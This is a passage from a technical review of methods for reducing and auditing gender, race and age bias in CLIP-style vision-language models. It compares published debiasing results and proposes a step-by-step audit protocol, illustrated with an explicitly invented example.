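Correcting bias in one attribute can still strengthen bias in another. When Gerych, Zhang and colleagues corrected hair-colour captions for gender bias, racial skew on FairFace rose from 0.606 to 0.837. (The paper lists these MaxSkew values as KL divergence, a related measure, but the column labels must be swapped, because KL divergence cannot exceed MaxSkew.) With the second step alone, racial skew was 0.594, so the increase probably came from the projection in the first step.

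BendVLM assumes that captions don't mention the protected attribute, and suggests using a language model or a word list to filter out those that do. The caption "A picture of a male nurse" would then stay unchanged, but a word list would again miss the dockworker.

### Keeping part of the group component

Lian and colleagues accept that fairness and usefulness conflict and look for a compromise between them. They have a language model write several versions of each caption for every group, then average the embeddings for each group. The differences between these averages define the group directions, so shared content, such as "doctor", stays in the caption. They then shrink the embedding's component along these directions without removing it completely, and rescale the embedding to length 1.

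A formula determines how much of the group component to keep. It measures the loss of usefulness as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. It then sets the fraction of the component that remains equal to the method's loss divided by the loss from full projection. For example, suppose an embedding of length 1 has a group component of 0.6. Full projection would remove all of it, at a loss of 0.20. The compromise leaves a group component of 0.24, at a loss of 0.08, and each is 40% of its maximum. For embeddings with smaller group components, the method keeps about 38%.

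Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the correction can change a match score. If *ℓ<sub>I</sub>* and *ℓ<sub>T</sub>* are the losses for the image and the text, then

$$|\text{new score}-\text{old score}|\ \le\ \sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}$$

This guarantee is too loose to protect a ranking. With a loss of 0.08 on each side, it allows a score to change by 0.8, while a gap of 0.004 between scores can decide the order. Lian and colleagues say the guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings and doesn't directly guarantee performance on a task.

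In practice, the method preserved matching better than the guarantee requires. With ViT-L/14 on Flickr30K, it lowered gender MaxSkew@1000 from 0.203 to 0.118, while the share of captions whose photograph ranked in the top five results fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%. CLIP-clip lowered the skew to a similar 0.117, but the share fell to 87.7%. Correcting only the images or only the captions left a skew of about 0.13, which suggests that both contribute to the bias.

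Classification improved much less. On FACET, the gender gap in the occupation with the largest gap narrowed only from 49.8 to 47.5 percentage points. Some bias remains because the method deliberately keeps over a third of each group component, but proxies such as uniforms could also contribute.

This method had little effect on captions that name a group. In Stable Diffusion, on the five prompts that matched their images worst, the generator produced the requested gender in 75.4% of cases without correction, 74.6% with this method and 53.4% with the caption projection. The supplement to *A Closed Form Solution* (2026) explains that a caption such as "a photo of a male" contains only group information and therefore needs no correction. But real embeddings of such captions also contain other information. If the captions for "male" and "female" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the component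 of either one along their difference has a length of only 0.22. The rest represents what they share, such as a photographed person.

### Changing the results instead of the scores

Re-ranking is a practical example of the objection about images and groups, because it can balance the groups without changing the order within any of them. Kong and colleagues (2023) take this approach to image search. *BendVLM* describes their method as removing some images of the majority group from the results. For example, if a search returns 15 men and 5 women, a system could keep the 5 best-matching men and all 5 women.

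Re-ranking can also handle groups with different spreads. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, a cut-off of 2 for the first group and 2.4 for the second would admit 2.3% of each. No correction that only equalises the average scores can do this. Since the embeddings don't change, searches for "a photo of a woman" or for a goldfish work as well as before.

As already mentioned, re-ranking fixes only one list and requires knowing which group every candidate belongs to. Zhao and Gordon's bound also still applies to tasks with correct answers. Most importantly, someone must decide which searches to balance and what share each group should have. Equal numbers of women and men are a sensible target for "a photo of a smart person". In an archive search for 19th-century dockworkers, the same target would either shorten the list to a few pictures or fill half of it with women who weren't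 dockworkers.

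## Whether more parameters make complete correction harder

Model size may also explain why correction is incomplete. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) might store its associations in too many places for a small edit at the end to reach them all. A model can be larger because it has more parameters, longer embeddings, or more components that process an embedding after the correction, but only the additional components clearly make correction harder.

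### A small edit behind a large encoder

A linear correction of a 512-number embedding is a matrix with 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries. CLIP ViT-B/32, which produces embeddings of this size, has about 150 million parameters by Ghate and colleagues' count, or roughly 570 times as many. ViT-L/14 has about 430 million parameters and produces 768-number embeddings.

The mismatch matters less than it seems in direct matching, because the model's parameters affect the score only through the embeddings. If a neutral caption scores 0.02 higher on average with images of men, one subtraction can close the gap, however many parameters produced it. Size is a bigger problem for edits inside the encoder. Yasser and colleagues neutralised a few attention heads, but most of the bias remained, whereas an edit to the final embedding acts on the contributions of all the heads at once.

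An edit at the output can only hide what earlier layers computed. Suppose the encoder treats any man in scrubs as a doctor and gives a male nurse and a male doctor identical embeddings. Any correction will then turn both into the same new embedding, so the model cannot use it to caption the two men differently. If the embeddings differ slightly, a correction could magnify the difference, but it would also magnify irrelevant differences of the same size. Retraining the encoder could restore the distinction, because the photographs still contain it. The earlier layers also still compute gender, so a program that takes its input from one of them bypasses the correction.

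### Longer embeddings

The number of coordinates in an embedding has little effect on the simplest corrections. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction whether the embedding has 512 coordinates or 768. Extra coordinates also don't make the groups' averages harder to estimate. If every embedding has norm 1, its variance summed over all coordinates is at most 1, so the expected squared error of an average over *n* photographs is at most 1/*n* regardless of the number of coordinates.

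Embedding length matters more for the relationships between coordinates. An embedding of 512 numbers has 131,328 different squares and products of two coordinates, and one of 768 numbers has 295,296. LEACE has to estimate the averages of all these terms to find the smallest edit, so it needs more photographs for longer embeddings. A nonlinear classifier can also use the terms to recover gender after a linear correction. Longer embeddings could therefore retain more information about gender, but this doesn't show that those of trained models do. Comparing ViT-L/14 with a smaller model wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because ViT-L/14 also has more parameters.

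### Larger models on biased tests

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of model size and misleading features. It tests 194 public image-text models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA's hair-colour task and UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. The models received no further training. The first two rows below show rank correlations, which are 1 if the larger model always does better and 0 if there is no overall trend. The last row compares models that differ only in the size of their image encoder.

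| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger encoder (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models are better at recognising objects, but this advantage largely disappears when two features mislead them. On UrbanCars pictures, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both suited the car, but 0.16 when both were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context is right.

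The near-zero correlation depends partly on the captions. With the 80 caption templates normally used for ImageNet, it rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be statistically significant for 194 independent models.

The average loss of 4.2 points is also concentrated in one model family. In 26 comparisons within 11 groups of matched models, larger encoders did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. When recalculated by family, the average is −14.9 points for the nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models and +1.5 for the other 17. For example, one SigLIP 2 model fell from 82.4% in the worst group at the smallest size to 34.4% at the next size. Only the SigLIP groups include that step in size, so either the step or the family could be responsible for the loss.

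The matched groups come closest to a causal test of size, but each group usually has only one trained model per size, so variation between training runs could explain some of the differences between sizes. The study also applied no corrections, so it gives no direct evidence that larger models are harder to correct. UrbanCars contains no social groups.

### Training data and social associations

Training data predicts social associations better than model size does. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associate different groups with pleasant and unpleasant things. In its regression, the choice of training dataset had a significant effect, while the number of parameters, the architecture and the number of training pairs did not. Measured bias was highest for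 datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality, 0.61 standard deviations above a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with "person". The regression also included associations with flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so its coefficients don't measure social bias alone.

In the study of 194 models, those trained on one of these filtered datasets had the best average worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Filtering for well-matched images and texts may therefore reduce some errors while strengthening social associations. Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between two datasets of similar size to curation alone. Models trained on the better dataset were also trained with an additional technique, and models trained without it on a similarly filtered dataset led by only about 9 points.

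More data can also make associations worse. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the share of Black men's faces that a ViT-L/14 model labelled "criminal" rose from 14% to 77.4% when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs.

### Corrections on small and large models

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested corrections on two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and on the same two sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart trained on LAION data. For each FairFace photograph, they found the best-matching caption from a set that included crime-related ones. The table shows the relative gap between how often women and men received a crime-related caption. A gap of 0.5 means that one gender received such captions 50% more often than the other.

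| Model and training pairs | Uncorrected | Caption projection | Learned tokens | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million | 1.19 | 0.11 | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million | 0.23 | 1.09 | – | – |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million | 2.18 | 0.12 | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion | 1.07 | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.89 |
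| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion | 2.65 | 0.79 | 1.96 | 1.92 |

Larger models were not consistently harder to correct. DeAR had a weak result on ViT-L/14, and the caption projection failed on the larger CLIP model, but the projection worked better on the larger OpenCLIP models than on the smaller ones. SANER helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one with 400 million training pairs, and did the opposite with 2 billion.

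A gap can also shrink while harm increases. The caption projection more than doubled the share of faces given crime-related labels in all six models, for example from 8% to 28% in the smaller CLIP model. In the larger OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs, it narrowed the gender gap but widened the average gap between racial groups from 4.02 to 6.84.

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data matters more than size. Their results fit that conclusion but cannot isolate the effect of size, because ViT-L/14 also cuts images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 and received larger images in this test. In the matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, patch size alone changed UrbanCars accuracy by an average of 6.8 points. Relative gaps are also unstable when a label is rare, and the larger OpenCLIP models gave only 3% of faces a crime-related label before correction.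 Some of Al Sahili and colleagues' summaries also don't match their figures. They describe CLIP's racial bias as roughly unchanged by size, but on FairFace the racial gap for crime rose from 1.81 to 5.28.

### When a language model writes the answer

Additional components create a more basic problem. In a chat system that accepts pictures, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small network called a connector converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the picture, the question, the words so far and everything the language model learned from text.

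Correcting the image embedding leaves those learned associations in place. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a male nurse and asks for a short story about "this nurse". If the correction has removed gender from the embedding, the language model must choose a pronoun based only on the word "nurse", and it may write "she". It would do the same for a female nurse, so a test that compares answers about men and women would show no difference, even though the correction had made the answers more stereotyped.

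However, the language model isn't always the main source of bias. In *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a test of social bias in educational settings, one measure of racial bias was 0.012 when models received only text and 0.215 when they received pictures. The language models may have learned to avoid stereotypes about groups named in text but not about groups shown in pictures.

Size has no consistent effect in these systems either. *Melange* (2026) found that fairness consistently improved with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but not in other families.

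### Switching off "social neurons"

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* introduces DebiasLens, which edits representations inside a model. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers as a longer list, mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the original from it. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Because only a few are active for any picture, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a female face. The method has three steps:

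1. Train the autoencoder on photographs of faces, without group labels.
2. Use group labels to find neurons that are active for at least 90% of one group's pictures but don't reach 90% for any other group. The most active of these becomes the group's "social neuron".
3. Set the social neurons to zero, reconstruct the embedding and mix the result with the original.

If *v* is the original and *v̂* the reconstruction, the corrected version is

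$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

The main experiments used α = 0.6, which keeps 40% of the original. Training the autoencoder adjusts about 17 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for fine-tuning a whole chat model.

With adjectives as captions, DebiasLens lowered the gender MaxSkew of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 0.219 to 0.142 when applied to the image encoder and to 0.071 when applied to the text encoder. But in a control experiment on the image encoder, switching off the gender neurons gave a skew of 0.139, and switching off random neurons gave 0.141. Almost all of the improvement must therefore have come from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the embedding. The choice of neurons did matter for age and race. With α = 1, switching off the race neurons gave a racial skew of 0.435, compared with 0.576 for random neurons.

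A classifier also recognised gender from 95.9% of the original image embeddings, 95.2% of the mixed ones and 92.7% of the pure reconstructions. According to the paper, no single linear direction can consistently separate the groups after reconstruction, but the last figure shows that gender was still easy to detect.

For chat models, DebiasLens edits the image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. In the test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes-or-no questions about people in photographs, including their skills. The first four rows show the share of questions for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between women and men.

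| Questions about | Uncorrected | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 35.0% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Skills | 71.4% | 61.9% | 28.6% |
| Traits | 70.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Gendered traits | 75.0% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| General ability (MME score) | 1,440 | 1,454 | 1,152 |

At α = 0.6, general ability was intact but most of the differences remained. For occupations, the figures are consistent with a drop from 14 of 40 questions to 13. The full reconstruction removed more of the bias but lowered the general score by a fifth. The method did better on InternVL2-8B, where it reduced the share of such differences by 40 to 50%. On a separate test, with questions that couldn't be answered from the picture, that model's accuracy for age rose only from 43.1% to 47.5%.

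Developers can also intervene while the language model generates text. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) combines predictions from counterfactual perspectives on the same case, which reduced gender differences in the use of stereotypical words by 38% and in positive or negative tone by about two thirds. Such a method can affect associations in the language model that an image correction cannot, but it too left some bias.

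### Why CLIP's bias may not carry over

If the language model and connector contribute so much, the bias of the original CLIP model may not predict the bias of the finished system well. Consistent with this, Ramos and colleagues found no significant link between the two. They compared ten CLIP models with different levels of bias but similar ImageNet accuracy, between 60% and 65%, so that general ability would not confuse the comparison. Even the direction of a gap often failed to carry over. For example, a CLIP model that found captions more accurately for lighter-skinned people did not necessarily produce a system that answered questions about them more accurately.

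The models' embedding spaces did become more alike during training, as their explanation requires, but that doesn't prove the biases converged too. Small differences between groups can change an answer while hardly affecting the overall similarity of two embedding spaces. The experiment also compared models that happened to differ in bias, rather than correcting one model and following the effect. Ghate and colleagues describe an earlier study of language models that did intervene this way and found that reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards.

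A correction to CLIP's final embedding might not reach the language model. The connector that Ramos and colleagues trained follows a common design and takes its input from the image encoder's second-to-last layer. If a developer removed gender from the final embedding and then built a chat system with this kind of connector, the system would still use the uncorrected representation.

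## How to test a corrected model for remnant biases

A bias can disappear from a corrected model's search results but remain in its embeddings, or the reverse, so an auditor needs several different tests. The table lists seven steps.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure bias and matching quality before and after | Whether the correction reached its own goal, and at what cost | Anything outside the chosen captions and pictures |
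| 2. Repeat with new captions, wordings and pictures | A correction that works only on the examples used to build it | Captions and pictures that nobody tried |
| 3. Train new probes on the corrected embeddings | Group information that a later program could use | Information too complex for the probes |
| 4. Examine clusters and nearest neighbours | Skew in searches that start from a picture | Information that doesn't affect closeness |
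| 5. Test other attributes and combinations | Biases that the correction strengthened or never addressed | Groups without labels |
| 6. Change only a person's apparent group | The effect of appearance itself | Effects of clothing and background |
| 7. Test the finished application | Biases that users will meet | Which component causes them |

### Measuring before and after

The auditor runs the original and the corrected model on the same captions and photographs. The test of how well each model matches captions to photographs needs to cover people as well as objects. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which corrects models for bias between Indian states, tested performance on 35 classification datasets and found an average drop of only 0.13% for one model. But those datasets include cars and aircraft, so the average could hide a larger drop in recognising people. The ABLE score could also hide such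 a drop.

MaxSkew@k depends on *k*, partly because short lists are uneven by chance. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) randomly ordered photographs from a gender-balanced part of MS-COCO and got a MaxSkew of 0.14 for the top 25 and 0.07 for the top 100. CLIP scored 0.24 and 0.19 on the same photographs, so it looks less biased on the longer list, although it exceeds the random score by slightly more there. An auditor should therefore report the score of a random ranking next to the model's.

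MaxSkew also measures only the most over-represented group. If one of seven equally large groups vanished from the results and the other six shared them equally, MaxSkew would be only ln(7/6) = 0.15. Seth and colleagues therefore also report MinSkew, the same logarithm for the most under-represented group. When they applied DeAR to CLIP and tested negative captions on FairFace, MaxSkew for race fell from 0.84 to 0.62, but MinSkew went from −5.12 to −6.28, which means the most under-represented group became even more under-represented.

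A third measure covers the whole ranking. Berg and colleagues call it NDKL and define it as

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{d_{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *D<sub>i</sub>* is the mix of groups in the first *i* results, *D* is the desired mix, and *d<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far apart the two are (0 if identical). The logarithm gives early positions more weight, and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1.

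A correction can improve either MaxSkew or NDKL and leave the other almost unchanged. When Han and colleagues corrected a model for age bias, MaxSkew on UTKFace fell from 0.421 to 0.151, while NDKL barely changed, from 0.229 to 0.226. On FACET, MaxSkew stayed at 0.74, while NDKL fell from 0.367 to 0.330. A developer who reported only one metric could choose the one that made the correction look better.

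"Skew" has more than one definition. Zhao and colleagues' formula for search uses the logarithm with the largest absolute value. If a search returns 70 men and 30 women from a balanced pool, this formula gives 0.51, whereas MaxSkew gives 0.34. Seth and colleagues found with DeAR that results also depend on whether the cut-off is a fixed number of top photographs or a fixed score. The auditor should choose the formula and the cut-off before seeing the results, and publish the raw counts for each group.

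### Telling a difference from noise

Zhao and colleagues report a search skew (mean ± standard deviation over ten runs) of 0.074 ± 0.062 for SFID, which overwrites coordinates, and 0.070 ± 0.057 for their own method, SPD, which removes directions. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.026, roughly six times the measured difference of 0.0045. Establishing such a small advantage would take about 1,300 runs of each method. But the fall from 0.172 without a correction to 0.074 with SFID is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

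Running both methods on the same photographs and comparing them pair by pair reduces noise. *GGSS* (2026), which presents a correction for models that generate text about pictures, gives a good protocol. Its models always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating a run can't measure uncertainty. The researchers instead randomly resampled the test items 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. They did the same with the identities behind the items, which matters because ten pictures of one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence. To compare two methods, they randomly flipped the sign of the difference on each item and checked how often the flips produced a gap as large as the real one.

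### New captions and new wordings

Captions used to build a correction are a poor test of it. Berg and colleagues tested their learned tokens on 33 adjectives, but ten of these were also used in training, so the published average mixes training words with new ones. An auditor should report the two sets separately and also test occupations and activities, for which Hirota and colleagues found that the same tokens helped little or not at all. The 374 words in the SO-B-IT taxonomy are a convenient source of test words.

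Each word also needs several sentence templates, because small changes in wording can reverse a result. Berg and colleagues found this with WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. For a concept *c*, such as "career", WEAT first calculates

$$s(c)=\text{average}\cos(c,\text{images of men})-\text{average}\cos(c,\text{images of women})$$

It then compares two sets of concepts, such as career words and family words. The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average values of *s*, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the concepts.

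The test's effect size had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace. Small changes to the template also flipped the sign within each dataset, so the same model could appear biased in either direction. Berg and colleagues suggest the test fails because it was designed for single words rather than whole captions.

WEAT can also fail to detect an improvement. If a correction shrank every *s* to a hundredth of its former value, the standard deviation would shrink equally, so the effect size would stay the same even if the differences had become too small to affect most rankings.

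### New pictures and their backgrounds

A correction may also fail on new photographs. Han and colleagues' age correction, which cut MaxSkew by almost two thirds on UTKFace, lowered it only from 0.657 to 0.641 on FairFace. The auditor should therefore test the model on at least one collection that the developer didn't use, preferably the photographs that the application will search.

Subsets of a single collection can differ greatly, as Ramos and colleagues found with photographs of guitars. To find these subsets, they used k-means to split the photographs into six clusters in each of 29 models, then kept the sets of at least 100 photographs that fell in the same cluster in every model. An auditor can use the same procedure to find subsets where a correction failed.

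A skew can also come from the backgrounds of the photographs instead of the model. In MS-COCO, men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. Smith and colleagues covered every person with black pixels and trained a classifier to predict gender from the rest of the picture. Its AUROC was 63.4%, compared with 71.9% when people were visible and 50% for random guessing. Another classifier reached 78.0% using only captions with gendered words removed.

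A search for someone on a skateboard returns mostly men if most of the skateboarders in the collection are men, even if the model ignores gender. One test measured this effect using a ranker with no access to gender, which compared the words in a gender-neutral caption with the words in each photograph's own neutralised captions. On the balanced photographs, its MaxSkew for the top 100 results was 0.18, almost the same as CLIP's 0.19. A score of 0.19 on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that CLIP itself prefers one gender, and correcting the model until it scores zero could make it ignore skateboards.

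Unequal numbers of women and men in the test set add to the problem. In the full set, men appear in about 70% of the photographs with a gender label. Smith and colleagues also calculated Bias@K, the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results divided by their sum. On the top ten results, a random ranking scored 0.40 and CLIP scored 0.23, so choosing photographs at random is more biased by this measure than using CLIP.

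### New probes and nearest neighbours

A new classifier may still detect a targeted attribute in the corrected embeddings when the classifier used to train the correction no longer can. The auditor therefore trains new probes on those embeddings and tests them on photographs of people who were not in the probes' training data. A linear probe, a small neural network and a kernel classifier are a reasonable minimum, because each can miss information that another finds.

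Before training a probe, the auditor should rescale every coordinate to the same variance, because most training procedures discourage large weights and the probe may otherwise miss a gender signal that the correction has only shrunk. If the application uses photographs of whole people, the auditor must also test probes on such photographs, even if the correction used cropped faces.

High probe accuracy means that later uses of the embeddings could be biased, but it does not prove that current results are. The auditor should also run probes for other attributes to see what else the correction removed. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten age directions, a probe's accuracy on race fell from 71.4% to 30.8%. It is more likely that the correction had begun to delete general information about faces than that it had also reduced racial bias.

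For the fourth step, the auditor can adapt Gonen and Goldberg's tests to photographs. In the simplest version, the auditor finds the 100 nearest neighbours of each photograph and counts how many show someone of the same gender. If gender had no influence, the expected count in a balanced collection would be 50. If the count falls from 80 to 70 after a correction, a search for pictures similar to a photo of a male engineer will still return mostly men.

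Backgrounds can distort this test's results too, because two kitchen photographs may be neighbours for reasons unrelated to gender. Counting neighbours only among people with the same occupation and setting reduces the problem. A result near 50 is reassuring only for image-to-image search.

### Other attributes and combinations

A correction for gender can strengthen a bias in race or age, so the auditor repeats the earlier steps for attributes that the developer didn't correct. Some important attributes are missing from the standard labels. FairFace, for example, puts all Indian people in one group, so a test with its labels can't reveal differences between Indian states. *IndicFairFace* tested for these differences with a simulated job application. Before correction, the accuracy of one model, MobileCLIP2-S0, was zero for people from 11 states and territories, including Assam and Nagaland.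 After correction, it was between 63% and 84%.

Combinations of attributes also need their own tests. In Mertia and colleagues' experiment on city and country cars, accuracy was much lower when two features were misleading than when only one was. Berg and colleagues expected their method to work about as well for combined groups as for single attributes, but they did not test this.

Small groups make these tests noisy. In a random top 100, MaxSkew averages about 0.18 with four equally large groups, more than twice its average with two. Two genders, seven race groups and four age groups make 56 combinations, so a top 100 contains fewer than two people per combination on average. To test groups this small, the auditor needs longer lists or counts pooled over many captions.

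### Changing only the apparent group

In an ordinary photo collection, women and men differ in clothing, setting and pose as well as gender. A counterfactual image test removes most of the other differences by editing one photograph into several versions that differ only in the person's apparent group. To test a CLIP model, the auditor compares the versions' scores for a neutral caption and counts how often each group's version scores higher.

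Smith and colleagues used this approach to create GenSynth. An image editor changed only the area around the person, following instructions such as "make this person look like a woman". An automatic filter compared the edited images with real photographs and discarded poor edits. This left 3,973 scenes, each with one female and one male version. The table shows MaxSkew for the top 100 results.

| Model | Real photographs, balanced by gender | Edited pairs |
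|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Berg and colleagues' learned tokens (ViT-B/16) | 0.21 | 0.19 |

CLIP-clip had 0.05 less skew than uncorrected CLIP on real photographs, but only 0.01 less on the edited pairs. Deleting coordinates therefore seems to have weakened associations between gender and scenes more than it changed how the model responds to the people themselves. The third row gives little information about the learned tokens, because the table has no uncorrected ViT-B/16 for comparison.

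Smith and colleagues conclude that image backgrounds account for much of the gender bias measured in these models. Their results support this for the differences between models, but not for the overall level of bias. Every scene in GenSynth has a version of each gender, so a model that responded only to backgrounds would rank the two versions next to each other and have a skew near 0. CLIP's skew was 0.18, which corresponds to a split of roughly 60 to 40. Part of this skew may come from the image-editing tool, which could exaggerate features such as beards or pink clothes.

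### The face-only study of 2026

For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 480 images called FOCUS. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, cook, doctor, lawyer, nurse and teacher. They then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, showing a woman and a man from each of five race groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and white). They instructed the editor to change only the face, and the hair where necessary, and to keep the clothing, pose, expression, age and background the same.

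The edits mostly changed the face, as intended, with an average change of 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked. But in about 12% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph.

Chen and colleagues tested the chat models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, all from 2024 or 2025. None is a corrected CLIP model, so the study demonstrates the method but does not show how well any embedding correction works.

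In the first task, a model saw two versions of one photograph and chose the person who seemed to earn more, to be better educated, or to be easier to approach for directions. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19% of all comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. Among the comparisons about approaching someone, they discarded 35%.

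The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as more approachable. For income, they often favoured white men and rarely chose Black women. In 59% to 79% of the pairings between race-gender groups, depending on the model, one group won more than 90% of the income comparisons. For approachability, only 3% to 28% of pairings were this lopsided.

The instructions limit what we can conclude from these results. The models were told to judge as people in society might, even if the judgement reflected a stereotype. A model that has learned a stereotype but would never use it in a real decision could therefore score badly.

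In the second task, the models saw one image at a time and estimated the person's salary bracket or level of education. They generally put men in higher salary brackets than women, and white people in higher brackets than most other groups. GPT-5 rated women as better educated than men, although in the paired comparisons it had tended to choose men as better educated. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on how the question is asked. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same answer whatever the picture, so the small differences between groups in its answers are not evidence that it is fair.

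The third task came closest to a real decision. The model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Chen and colleagues combined 50 biographies with 80 portraits for each of six occupations, which made 24,000 cases. The table shows the number of occupations in which the recommended salary differed significantly by race or gender.

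| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |

Each column summarises 18 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. The evidence is therefore strong for race in Llama and weak for gender overall. The largest gaps appeared for CEOs, but the racial gaps for CEOs were not significant in GPT-5 or Gemini. The tests may also overstate the certainty of these results, because each portrait appears with 50 biographies, so a flaw in one edited face affects all 50 cases.

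Chen and colleagues repeated the second task with a different image editor on 12 of the photographs. For GPT-5, the salary gap favored the same gender with both editors in every occupation they could compare, but for Gemini and Qwen this was true in only half of them. Some individual gaps may therefore come from the editor or the small number of photographs, so an auditor should use two editors and far more than eight photographs per occupation.

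They also report that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of group differences in the second task, stayed above zero whenever they resampled the photographs. This is weak evidence of bias, because the measure can't be negative and random variation pushes it above zero even without bias. The average gaps, which can be positive or negative, were reliably different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question for gender, and in four for race.

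The face-only method can miss biases that depend on context. On VisBias, an earlier set of ordinary photographs, Gemini's salary answers for women and men differed from its overall pattern about twice as much as on FOCUS. The two sets contain different photographs, but the result suggests that clothing and background add to the effect of faces. If a corrected model treats both photographs in each edited pair alike but still returns skewed search results, proxies such as clothing and background are the likely cause.

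### Testing the finished application

Results from Ghate and colleagues and from Ramos and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps are a better guide to direct image search than to systems that have been trained further. The auditor should therefore test the application as its users use it, with their searches, photographs and question formats, and with any re-ranking switched on.

To test a captioning system, Ramos and colleagues used a measure called LIC. It compares two classifiers, one trained to guess a person's gender from captions written by people and the other from the system's captions. Words like "woman" are masked first so that the classifiers rely on other differences, such as mentions of kitchens. Each classifier's score counts its correct guesses, weighted by confidence, and LIC is the score for the system's captions minus the score for the human ones. A positive value means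 that the system's captions reveal gender more clearly than the human captions do. For systems that answer questions, a related measure checks whether the system links an answer with a group more strongly than the correct answers do.

An application test measures the bias that users experience but doesn't identify its source. Running the application once with the original embeddings and once with the corrected ones, changing nothing else, shows how much the correction changed that bias.

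### An invented audit

Suppose a photo site uses ten captions with adjectives to correct CLIP for gender bias. An auditor has 10,000 labelled photographs, half of women and half of men, and counts the men in the top 100 results for each of six neutral captions. The site used the first three captions to build its correction, and the last three are new.

| "A photo of a …" | Men before | MaxSkew before | Men after | MaxSkew after |
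|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart person | 68 | 0.31 | 52 | 0.04 |
| friendly person | 38 | 0.22 | 49 | 0.02 |
| honest person | 45 | 0.10 | 47 | 0.06 |
| leader | 72 | 0.36 | 69 | 0.32 |
| genius | 80 | 0.47 | 71 | 0.35 |
| homemaker | 18 | 0.49 | 24 | 0.42 |

For "homemaker", the top 100 corrected results contain 76 women, so MaxSkew is ln(0.76/0.50) = 0.42. If gender had no influence, the top 100 would contain between 40 and 60 men about 96% of the time. After the correction, the results for the site's own captions are all within that range, with an average MaxSkew of 0.04. The results for the new captions are all outside it, and their average MaxSkew has fallen only from 0.44 to 0.36. The changes of 3, 9 and 6 places are so small that the correction may not have helped with new captions at all.

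The corrected model seems to match captions to photographs about as well as the original. In a search with 1,000 ordinary captions, the right photograph was among the top five results for 860 captions before the correction and 852 after it. It fell out of the top five for 30 captions and moved into it for 22. If both changes were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

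The auditor then trains a new linear probe on 8,000 of the corrected embeddings and tests it on the other 2,000. The probe correctly classifies 905 of 1,000 women and 895 of 1,000 men, an accuracy of 90% (1,800/2,000) with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Accuracy was 95% before the correction.

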